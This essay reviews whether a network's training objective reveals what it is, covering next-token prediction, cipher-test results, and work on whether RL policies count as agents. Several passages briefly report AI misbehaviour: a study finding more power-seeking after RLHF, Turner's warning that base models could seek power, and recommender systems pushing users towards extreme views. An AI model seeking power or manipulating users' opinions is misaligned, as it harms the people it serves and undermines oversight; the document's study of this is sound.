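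Knowing what happens next doesn't by itself tell an agent what to do. In ALFWorld, opening a cabinet may produce a long list of objects irrelevant to the task, while heating a mug produces one short line and may be the step the task depends on. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three components, each a small set of parameters added to the same 4-billion-parameter model. The policy proposes actions, the world model predicts the environment's reply to each, and the critic estimates the chance of eventual success after that reply.

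They tested the division of labour by varying how an agent chose among four proposed actions. The agent succeeded in 56.9% of games when it chose by majority vote, 66.4% when it used the critic's estimate after a predicted reply, and 70.4% when it used the estimate after the real reply. The predicted replies improved the choice of action only after the critic had valued them. With all three trained together, the policy acting alone succeeded in 87.5% of games, compared with 63.5% for the standard method.

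### Which differences survive

The policy gradient can reproduce the log-loss update, and a proper scoring rule can serve as a reward, so you can't tell from the name of the training method what a network has learned to do. Training favours a forecast if the average score peaks when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies, but if the average score is a straight-line function of those probabilities, training favours putting all the probability on the option that scores best on average.

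A second difference lies in where the tokens come from. Text can teach a network something it would almost never have written. If the next token in a document has a probability of one in a million under the current model, log loss still pushes its raw score up with nearly full strength the first time the document appears. A policy gradient that starts from the same model would need about a million samples before it rewarded that token once. The factor $1/\pi$ makes the two equal on average, but only over a number of samples that nobody can afford. (Training on its own samples also means that a model's present behaviour shapes its future training data, a feedback loop that ordinary pretraining on a fixed archive lacks.)

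Prediction training and reinforcement learning also get different information from each example. A document shows which token was right, while a reward shows only how well the model's attempted response turned out. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of software that forwards a message to one department. The result shows whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the correct one remains unknown. When the answer is known in advance, direct scoring reaches the same optimum with less noise, so the paper uses it.

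Reinforcement learning has the advantage when nobody has written the answer down. Log loss compares the network's probabilities with an actual next token, so it can't score a route that appears nowhere in the archive. A reward can score that route once the model has written it and somebody has walked it.

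## Does the way a network was trained tell us what the network is?

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a network until it predicts text well. Many people conclude from this that the finished network is a text predictor, so it must be guessing or can't really reason. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, opens by objecting to this inference.

Inferring what a network is from how it was trained relies on an unstated premise, that a system optimised for a task must work by attending to that task. There are good reasons to doubt this. But some researchers have correctly predicted how models would fail from the task they were trained on, so the training task must tell us something about how models behave.

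### Levels of optimisation

Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* disputes the premise by describing people as products of one optimisation process inside another. Evolution selected genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome has no room for a person's native language or their mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. The theory of predictive coding holds that a brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when the prediction fails. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token training to predictive coding.

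Neither target shows up in people's thoughts. Someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about having children, although selection for having children built the brain they are using. Carrying the one doesn't feel like predicting a teacher's next word either, even if that is partly how the person learned to add. Evolution shaped a monk's brain for reproduction, but he still uses it to choose celibacy. Alexander concludes that next-token training likewise doesn't tell us what a network's computation looks like.

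Alexander admits that the comparison with evolution is "slightly off". The company's pursuit of profit corresponds to evolution, and next-token training corresponds to the brain's prediction of its senses. Alexander keeps the evolutionary version because it is easier to teach. The more accurate version depends on predictive coding, which is much less well established than natural selection, and Alexander calls even that analogy close rather than exact.

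Alexander doesn't discuss another difference between evolution and pretraining, which is how detailed the feedback is. Evolution provides one rough signal per lifetime about a whole genome, while pretraining adjusts every parameter after each batch of text, in the direction that would have improved the prediction. I therefore expect a network's habits to follow its training target more closely than human habits follow reproduction.

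The argument holds despite both problems, because a single case in which the mechanism differs from the training target is enough to refute the premise. But as a commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, pointed out, the post doesn't show that models are intelligent, only that the label "next-token predictor" can't settle whether they are. Alexander also suggests that the inside of a network probably looks like a world model, and that claim needs evidence from inside networks.

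### When a thing gets a new function

On one influential philosophical account, an object's function is what somebody designed it to do. On this view, training history helps settle what a network is. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) accept this way of thinking in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, but point out that a chatbot's history continues after pretraining.

They start by asking why nobody calls a language model "just a number cruncher", when all it does is arithmetic on arrays of numbers. They answer that developers adjusted the arithmetic until it predicted words, which gave it the function of predicting words. Anyone who accepts that answer should also ask what developers then adjusted the network to do.

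Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a new use changes a thing's function only when its makers go on to optimise it for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children played with it, the manufacturer started to sell it as a toy, added colours and made moulds for it. WD-40 began as a product for displacing water from machine parts. Plenty of people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems to have left the basic formula largely alone. The researchers conclude that Play-Doh became a toy, whereas WD-40 is still a water displacer that happens to lubricate. By this test, chat models are like Play-Doh, because developers have trained them to answer questions and give advice.

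A base model has had no such training. Someone may sample trail directions from it, but by the same test, that use doesn't make it a guide. The argument therefore doesn't rule out "just a next-token predictor" as a description of a base model's function.

Two things complicate this verdict. First, developers sometimes shape pretraining with later uses in mind. Wu, Wang and colleagues, for example, compared pretraining rewards by how well the models did after reinforcement learning, and a base model selected in that way has already been optimised for something besides forecasting. Second, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out, next-token prediction can implement a policy over actions once an engineer puts the model in a loop with tools and feeds the results back in as text. The network is unchanged, but the engineer has designed the whole system to act.

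Function mostly determines what counts as a fault. When the base version of Llama 3.1 wandered from George W. Bush to the governor of Florida, it was working properly, because web pages wander too. The same answer from a chat model would be a defect. But a thing's function doesn't reveal how it works inside. A few changes turned a wallpaper cleaner into a toy, and fairly small changes to a network might turn a predictor into an adviser while leaving most of its computation the same.

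### Explaining by tokens and explaining by genes

Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument is about explanation, and it also applies to base models. They compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. The first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. Next-token prediction can't explain this difference, because both models do it.

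They see the same weakness in the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made famous a decade later. On this view only genes are units of selection, so an account of how genes get copied should explain everything that needs explaining. But some cases are hard to explain this way, such as genetic elements that spread by copying themselves at the expense of the genome they sit in. To understand these, a biologist has to follow selection both among the elements and among whole genomes, which have to keep working. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, units such as organisms whose dealings with their environment determine which replicators persist.

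Tokens in a language model are analogous to genes. The software assembles a paragraph one token at a time, but a paragraph that answers a question has an organisation that no single token has. The network had to learn about that organisation to predict well, and an explanation based only on token-by-token assembly leaves it out.

Grzankowski and colleagues say that the analogy has a formal basis. A simple learner gives a response more weight each time it succeeds. If we read the weights as shares of a population and success as fitness, the learner undergoes natural selection, and the best responses take over. They do take over under a plain reward, but not under log loss. Because of the factor $1/\pi$ in the log-loss update, a word's fitness is its frequency in the text divided by its current share, so a word has the advantage when its share is below its frequency. Biologists call this frequency-dependent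 selection, and here it leads to a stable mixture of words, whereas a plain reward would leave only the most common one.

The explanatory argument shows that "next-token prediction" is not a complete explanation of a model. It is weaker against explanations by training in general. The two models differ mostly because one learned from text about baseball and the other from text about baking. Anyone explaining a model by its training should therefore cite the data as well as the objective.

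### Debunking a capacity by citing its origin

People often cite a model's training to show that it lacks some ability. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a common mistake they call the redescription fallacy, which is to describe a system in low-level terms, such as matrix multiplication or next-token prediction, and conclude that it lacks a higher-level capacity. That conclusion needs the further premise that nothing fitting the low-level description could have the capacity. A brain can also be described in low-level terms, as firing neurons, and it has higher-level capacities.

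Millière and Buckner also want evidence before crediting language models with higher-level capacities. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses like an adult because its makers have stored a good reply to everything anybody might say to it. Most philosophers deny that Blockhead is intelligent. Millière and Buckner treat the suspicion that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, which evidence has to refute. The hypothesis is serious because large networks can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, so a model's good answers, like its training objective, don't reveal the mechanism that produces them.

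*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) separates the debunking arguments into two kinds. The first kind treats a capacity as unnecessary to explain what the model writes. One such argument is that the model writes things that look like reasoning because its training text contains a great deal of reasoning, so there is no need to suppose that it reasons.

This argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one that cites training is better. Often they don't compete. Predicting the token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and completing a syllogism about Socrates is a logic problem. A network could have learned to solve such problems because solving them lowered its loss. Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that the explanation by training is uninformative because it fits any output after the fact. Suppose a model passes a test that requires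 keeping track of somebody's false belief. If it passed because it can represent what other people believe, it should pass other tests of the same ability. We can't infer whether it will from the fact that developers trained it to predict the next token.

The second kind of argument is that the training rules the capacity out. Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 paper introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", argued that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it because the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent readers' states of mind by predicting what people write, or later by adapting to what human raters prefer. Anyone who says that a network hasn't learned to do this needs to show that it hasn't.

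They concede one case, which is that models can describe conscious experiences. Training on human descriptions of experience is plausibly a complete explanation of that ability, and it competes with the explanation that the models are conscious. This case differs from arithmetic because a network needs something that performs addition to answer new sums correctly, but it can write a convincing account of a headache without having a headache.

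### Failures predicted from the training task

The complaint that training explains everything and predicts nothing has a strong counterexample. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the training task, worked out where language models ought to have trouble, and then ran the tests. ("Autoregression" here means next-word prediction.)

McCoy and colleagues borrowed their approach from cognitive science and biology, where researchers often make sense of an ability by asking what problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcracker, for example, stores thousands of seeds a year in the ground and has to find them again months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds. A language model was trained to solve the problem of predicting the next word of Internet text. McCoy and colleagues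 therefore expected models to do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines that answer.

Bayes' rule gives the reason for the second prediction:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

The last factor is how likely the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A coded message has only one correct decoding, so $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ should be zero for every other sentence, and the last factor shouldn't matter. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give near misses some probability. Suppose it gives $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ a value of 0.9 for the correct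 sentence and 0.01 for a near miss. If the two sentences are equally common in English, the correct one gets 99% of the probability. If the near miss is a thousand times as common, the correct one gets 0.9/(0.9 + 10), or about 8%.

In the tests, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its mistakes were often fluent. For example, it decoded a message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

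The effect of rarity was even larger. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online: 1 is the obvious first example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these and below 3% on all twenty-two others. McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps in other tasks:

| Task | GPT-4, common version | GPT-4, rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 76% (shift of 3) | 2% (shift of 2) |
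| Form an acronym | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
| Apply a linear function | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (arbitrary numbers) |

Sorting numbers works as a check because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending numbers and 80% on descending ones, so the accuracy gap nearly disappeared when the frequencies were similar.

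GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13. This fits less well, because 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents.

"Embers of Autoregression" claims only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them, and its tests mostly used plain prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step work. It also says that a model need not contain anything that calculates the two factors in Bayes' rule, as long as it behaves like a system that does. The paper's analysis left later training aside, but the effects were still there in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had both been through it.

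Failures like these don't by themselves show that a capacity is missing. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even to altered versions in which the mother had died. But people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many say two without noticing that it should have been Noah, and psychologists don't conclude from this that they can't read.

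### The same test on a reasoning model

Tests of OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, help show what further training changes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it several of the same tasks. It formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

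High scores hid some effects of rarity. o1 used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter acronyms than on ordinary ones, although it got nearly all of both right. Sorting into reverse alphabetical order looked as easy as sorting into alphabetical order until McCoy and colleagues chose lists in which every word began with "i". On those lists, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order, the more common task. A shift of 12 was as easy as a shift of 13 for the most likely sentences and harder for the rest.

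The Bayesian example suggests why reasoning would shrink the effect without removing it. If careful work lowers the value for the near miss from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability of the correct sentence rises from 8% to 90%, even though the near miss is still a thousand times as common. McCoy and colleagues mention two ways probability could still matter. The model writes its chain of thought by generating likely text, and it may also be more likely to produce lines of thought that end in a likely answer.

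They take the result as support for their approach, because they hold that an analysis of a system has to consider every kind of optimisation that shaped it. That is fair, but it makes the approach harder to test. If training pushes a model towards both good reasoning and likely text, a wide range of scores would fit. The approach still predicts that o1 will do better on common versions of a task than on rare ones, and the opposite result would have contradicted it.

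GPT-4 and o1 are old models, so their scores don't show how well current models handle ciphers. Researchers still use ciphers to study which answers a model tends to give before it has any evidence. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which small open models from Google and Meta receive random strings of letters and have to choose among the 26 possible shifts. The strings contain no message, so no shift is a better answer than any other, and a consistent preference has to come from the model. If the reasoning in *Embers of Autoregression* carries over, the models should choose shifts of 1, 3 and 13 more often than most others.

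### Is predicting people harder than being one?

Training a network to predict human text doesn't by itself limit the network to the abilities of the people who wrote the text, though that is another common inference from training. Predicting text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky (2023) shows with an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Somewhere on the Internet there are probably lists that give the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A network that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next, and for large enough primes nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer.

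Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper can require knowing more than the scientists did when they began the experiment. People also make mistakes, and a predictor scores better if it predicts which mistake will come next. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows somebody well enough to play all their errors but need not be error-prone herself.

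A commenter, Tom Shlomi, explained that the trick works because texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. Suppose a good enough predictor is trained on chess game records that list the winner first. If somebody then started a record with a win for white, the predictor could play better than the players in its data.

So the objective has no ceiling at human ability. In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he wrote the post in response to people who thought there was one. But he also ends the post by claiming that the networks are predictors, not imitators or simulators, and that it would be surprising if they thought as humans do. This doesn't follow from the difficulty of the task.

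Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied that the loss leaves open an important question, which is whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say or *by* predicting what a human would say. He proposed asking the model to forecast how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict the words of a person who reasons about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying people's reasoning steps, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He thought each method would be better in some respects, so the answer depends on the model and the question.

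Christiano also doubted that we can learn much about a network that is far from perfect by considering how hard perfect prediction is. In a game of rock paper scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption. That makes the game harder, in a sense, than proving a famous theorem, but a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive.

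Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued that a network has limited computation and has to use it where that reduces the loss most. Some human errors are too random to predict. Others are systematic, and the way to predict them with the least computation is often to repeat the process that produces them. Suppose a pupil forgets to carry and writes 27 + 35 = 52. A network could predict the 52 by working out the right answer and then modelling the pupil's confusion, but adding each column without carrying is less work. A network that did this would have been trained to predict, and would do so by imitating the pupil. A network that worked like Yudkowsky's actress is also possible, and would have the same loss.

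Training a network to predict doesn't guarantee that it will predict well. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that for certain kinds of task, the standard training procedure, which always gives the network the true preceding text, can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor.

### What an objective does tell us

The objective determines which changes to a network are kept during training. If we know both the objective and the data, we can often predict which tasks will be easier for a model and what its mistakes will look like when it is uncertain. McCoy and colleagues made predictions of this kind, which required knowing how often each task appears online as well as how log loss works. Such predictions become less reliable with each later stage of training that the analysis leaves out.

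The training objective doesn't determine the network's mechanism, even when training succeeds completely. Suppose a training archive consists of all 2,500 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 49. One network stores the answers in a table, and another calculates them by adding. Both give every correct answer a probability of 1, so their log loss and gradient are zero, and further training on the archive wouldn't change either network.

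Other facts can narrow the choice. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ sums of two nine-digit numbers, or roughly 800,000 for every parameter of a network with a trillion parameters. If a network of that size gets randomly chosen sums right, it can't be looking up the answers in a table. That conclusion rests on the network's size and its behaviour on new problems, so it would be just as sound if nobody knew the training objective. To tell the two small networks apart, somebody has to test them on 61 + 27 or look inside them.

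## Is the agent the network, or the process that trains it?

Reinforcement learning looks purposeful because, if developers change the reward and train again, they get a different network that scores well on the new reward. But a goal in the training objective needn't appear in the network, since networks with the same training and the same loss can work differently inside. Perhaps words like "agent" and "goal" fit the training process rather than the network it produces.

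### Where the word "agent" came from

In reinforcement learning, "agent" usually means the system that learns, and researchers often keep using the word for the network after training ends. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner argues that this habit has misled people, including Turner, into thinking that reinforcement learning creates agents and supervised learning doesn't. Turner compares it to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal" before the evidence is in. The name was in use by 1995, well before deep learning, so nobody chose it by comparing what policy gradients and next-token training do to a large network.

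A trained policy might still deserve to be called an agent. Turner's example is a network that searches three steps ahead for the course of action it predicts will result in the most diamonds. Whether a particular network does anything like this is an empirical question.

Turner considers five pieces of evidence that reinforcement learning does produce such networks, and finds most of them weak. Reinforcement learning works well on video games and robotics, which seem to call for autonomous behaviour. It can also reinforce behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but Turner thinks this may only mean that it gives feedback in more situations. In many methods, the policy's present behaviour affects its later training data, which might produce behaviour that perpetuates itself. Turner gives more weight to an experimental study that reported more power-seeking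 after RLHF, though Turner had only skimmed it. The last is that brains seem to learn partly by something like reinforcement learning, and people sometimes pursue goals.

Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning leads a network to combine abilities from pretraining in pursuit of goals. But Turner doesn't consider reinforcement learning much more dangerous than other ways of updating a network, and warns that a base model could seek power too.

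A commenter on Turner's essay gave a reason that seems better than any of the five. Next-token training scores every token, so an internal goal that distorts the network's predictions soon raises its loss on other text. A reward for finishing a long task doesn't specify the intermediate steps, and a network will rarely earn it without learning useful ones, such as finding a key before trying a locked door. This leaves more room for training to build general goals into the network, and makes those goals more useful. The argument depends on how rarely the reward comes, so it applies more to a coding agent that works for hours than to a chatbot graded on every reply.

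Other commenters doubted that reinforcement learning plays a special role in making models goal-directed. Direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy directly to people's choices, has the same optimum as RLHF. If it produced equally goal-directed models, the reinforcement-learning procedure could hardly be the cause. Someone replied that developers can also run this method in rounds, on fresh samples from the model, and that it should then count as reinforcement learning. A base model is also trained on a great deal of text by people who pursue goals, seek power and deceive each other, so it can imitate this behaviour before it receives any reward.

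### Plans and planners

A later reviewer of Turner's essay thought Turner had a point but took it too far. The reviewer defined an agent as a system that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plans. A reinforcement-learning algorithm fits this definition fairly well if we include the training. It learns about the environment, at least implicitly, and produces a plan, which is the policy. Running the policy carries out the plan.

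On this view, a frozen policy is like written trail directions. Somebody who wanted to reach a hut may have written them, but the directions don't want anything. The reviewer thought the case for calling the whole system an agent was stronger if it keeps learning while in use, but language models usually finish training before deployment.

The reviewer reached a similar conclusion by defining an agent by its results, as something that effectively pursues a goal in environments it doesn't know in advance. A system that keeps learning can adapt to a new environment if its learning algorithm is good enough, but a frozen policy may be useless outside the environment it was trained in. The exception would be a policy that could do reinforcement learning within its own context, using what it had just read and done, a possibility the reviewer called "far from obvious".

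Another commenter, Max H, objected to calling even a goal-directed policy an agent, because a policy is a mathematical function, and a function can't be an agent any more than source code can before somebody runs it. On this view, one should examine the running system, including the software that samples from the network and the system's connections to its surroundings. For a language model, that system also includes the text that builds up as it works.

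### Moving the cheese

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, made the question testable by experiment by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it "functional agency", because it concerns how a system behaves and not whether it has experiences.

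Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

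and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. So it goes right. Now the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse discover this over many trials. The two chances swap, and the mouse learns to go left. It would also switch sides if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice made the mouse slip three times in four.

Kenton and colleagues add two checks to find out what the mouse is adapting for. In the first, the experimenter puts the mouse on a random side whatever it chooses. If the mouse was choosing a side to get cheese, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice. In the second, the mouse gets cheese at random wherever it ends up. It should then stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the mouse behaves this way in both checks, the procedure labels its choice a decision and the cheese its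 goal. They prove that the procedure gives the right labels under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and never switch between equally good options without a reason.

Suppose a small network takes the mouse's place, going right with probability $\pi$ and receiving a reward of 1 for cheese. Its average reward is $0.7\pi + 0.3(1-\pi)$, the same straight line as for guessing "left" in the trail archive, so training pushes $\pi$ towards 1. If the experimenter moves the cheese and trains the network again, the average reward becomes $0.3\pi + 0.7(1-\pi)$, and training pushes $\pi$ towards 0. The network together with its training therefore passes the test.

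Suppose instead that the experimenter stops training while the network goes right, and then moves the cheese. The frozen network fails the test because it keeps going right. Its success rate falls from 70% to 30% and stays there, however many trials it gets.

Kenton and colleagues accept both results. They compare the case to a thermostat whose heater somebody has altered to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement-learning process as an agent but say that the learned policy in general isn't. They call it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

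The choice depends on what somebody wants to know. Counting the training process as part of the agent explains why the network goes right, because going right used to lead to cheese. A user who wants to predict what will happen if the cheese moves tomorrow and nobody retrains the network can treat the network alone as the agent.

### What including the training reveals

The process that creates a system can matter for its safety. For example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding such a system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. They concluded from a causal diagram that this system would have no incentive to change those opinions.

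Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, found that the conclusion depends on where the model of the user comes from. Developers would often fit this model to records of earlier users' clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the records would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the policy trained on them. The process as a whole would adapt to how its recommendations influence people, even if the finished network never calculated anyone's future opinions.

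The definition also classes some predictors as agents. In actor–critic reinforcement learning, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts the reward for each. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here. The critic's decision is its forecast, and its goal is a small squared error. (If the modeller merges the two components, the procedure finds one agent instead.)

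By the same reasoning, pretraining passes the test. If developers replaced log loss with a reward for matching the next word, training on the trail archive would produce a network that gives "left" a probability of 1 instead of 0.7. The probability the network gives counts as its decision, and the score is the consequence. So a predictor together with its training is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, and their test doesn't separate predictors from policies.

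In the comments on *Discovering agents*, the LessWrong post announcing the paper, Roman Leventov objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, so a thermostat combined with the history of its design seems an odd candidate. Another commenter asked whether a spinal reflex would count as a policy. A co-author replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The co-author suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

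Kenton and colleagues point out that the result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. The procedure labels the mouse's position as the decision if the diagram leaves out the mouse's choice, and as the goal if the diagram leaves out the cheese.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic problem with Kenton and colleagues' procedure, which needs separate variables for mechanisms, such as the mouse's rule for choosing and the slipperiness of the ice, but doesn't define what makes something a mechanism. Essentially the same causal model can be written without those variables, and the procedure then finds no agent in it. The method can make a disagreement about a trained network more precise, but its users still have to decide whether to include the training in the causal model.

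### Judging a system by its behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) avoids that decision by looking only at what a system has done. It compares two ways of predicting the system's behaviour. A device model describes the system as reacting to its inputs, while an agent model describes it as pursuing a goal, with occasional mistakes. Each model assigns a probability to the system's actions, and Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, turns these into the probability that the system is an agent.

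The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device model could react to whatever was in front of the triangle and to its last move. The agent model could have any of the four balloons as its goal. The table gives the negative log probability each model gave the whole path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Device model | Agent model |
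|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

These numbers are log losses summed over each path, so the test compares two predictors of the triangle. For the direct path to the balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as likely as the device description. The clumsy path still favours the agent description, because a simple set of reactions explains it even less well.

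On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device model scored 64.49 and an agent model with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, but an agent model that could occasionally change its goal scored 30.30. The result therefore depends on which devices and agents the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their probability as subjective.

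A frozen network can do well on this test. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go at a high level even without the program's search through possible moves. Describing it as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas describing it as an agent that wants to win at Go is much shorter. Orseau and colleagues say that such a system strongly invites the agent description, even though it only reacts to the board.

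Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this approach. If a system makes only one choice between left and right, the description "it goes right" is already so short that adding a goal can't shorten it. The approach can also make an accident look like a purpose. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it were trying to stop the water, but it wouldn't do anything differently in a wider pipe.

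AlphaGo's policy network is no accident, since training selected it for good play, but it would adapt no better than the rock. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep playing for more. Assuming that it wants to win is therefore a good way to predict its moves only under the ordinary rules.

### Learning without changing the weights

A language model's behaviour can improve while its parameters stay the same, because its input can include a record of what it has tried and what happened. In this sense a frozen network can learn, although we have assumed so far that it can't.

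Suppose the frozen network in the mouse's place receives the result of its previous trial. Its weights make it repeat the last move if that led to cheese and otherwise try the other side. While the cheese is on the right in 70% of trials, a move to the right succeeds, and a move to the left fails, 70% of the time. So whatever the network did last, it next moves right with probability 0.7, and it gets the cheese 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Once the cheese is on the left in 70% of trials instead, the same rule sends the network left 70% of the time.

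| System | Cheese mostly on the right | After the cheese moves |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, always goes right | 70% | 30% |
| Frozen, can see its last trial | 58% | 58% |
| Retrained after the move | 70% | 70% |

It isn't obvious whether the policy of the network with a record has changed. If the policy is the rule from the record to the next move, it has stayed the same, but if it is how often the network goes right, it has changed from 70% to 30%. In the usual formula for a language model, the situation is all the text so far, so the policy stays fixed by definition, however much the model's behaviour changes during a conversation. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, such a change counts as adaptation only if earlier trials are treated as experience and not as part of the current situation.

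Their own description of the mouse allows this, because the mouse can adapt to a change that lasts over many trials but not to one made in a single trial. Leventov objected that it is risky to assume that policies change only between trials, since people can change theirs after a single event.

Researchers call the general ability in-context reinforcement learning. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) describes the loop in a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The context starts empty. The network estimates the value of each possible action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. The system then adds the reward and the new situation to the context, and the network estimates the values again from the longer record. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) lists earlier reports of systems that adapted to new tasks in this way, including some that controlled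 simulated bodies.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved that fixed weights can do this. They found parameters that make a simplified transformer block run standard learning algorithms on the record in its context. One is SARSA, which updates its estimate of an action's value from the reward and the estimated value of the next action. Another is actor–critic, the method in which Kenton and colleagues found two agents. Liang and Lai also proved that, under certain conditions, training a network to copy a teacher algorithm leads to such parameters if it starts close enough to them. Their trained networks performed well in small, randomly generated environments that were not used in training.

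So the reviewer's exception is possible, because one learning process can produce another with its own actor and critic. But these networks were deliberately trained to have that ability. The results don't show that a chat model runs anything like SARSA when it reads an error message and tries a different command.

Language models can also adapt to a change that somebody describes to them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree in *Agency from a causal perspective*. For example, a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. The paper uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. It places language models at the highest level, learning from others, because they learn from human text in pretraining and can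 learn some things from their prompts.

A pure predictor could also adapt to a prompt in a way that looks like responding to the consequences of its advice. Suppose a base model's prompt describes a landslide that has carried away the left-hand path, and ends with "At the fork, turn". The model will probably give "right" a higher probability than it would without the landslide, because people who know about a landslide don't usually direct their readers towards it.

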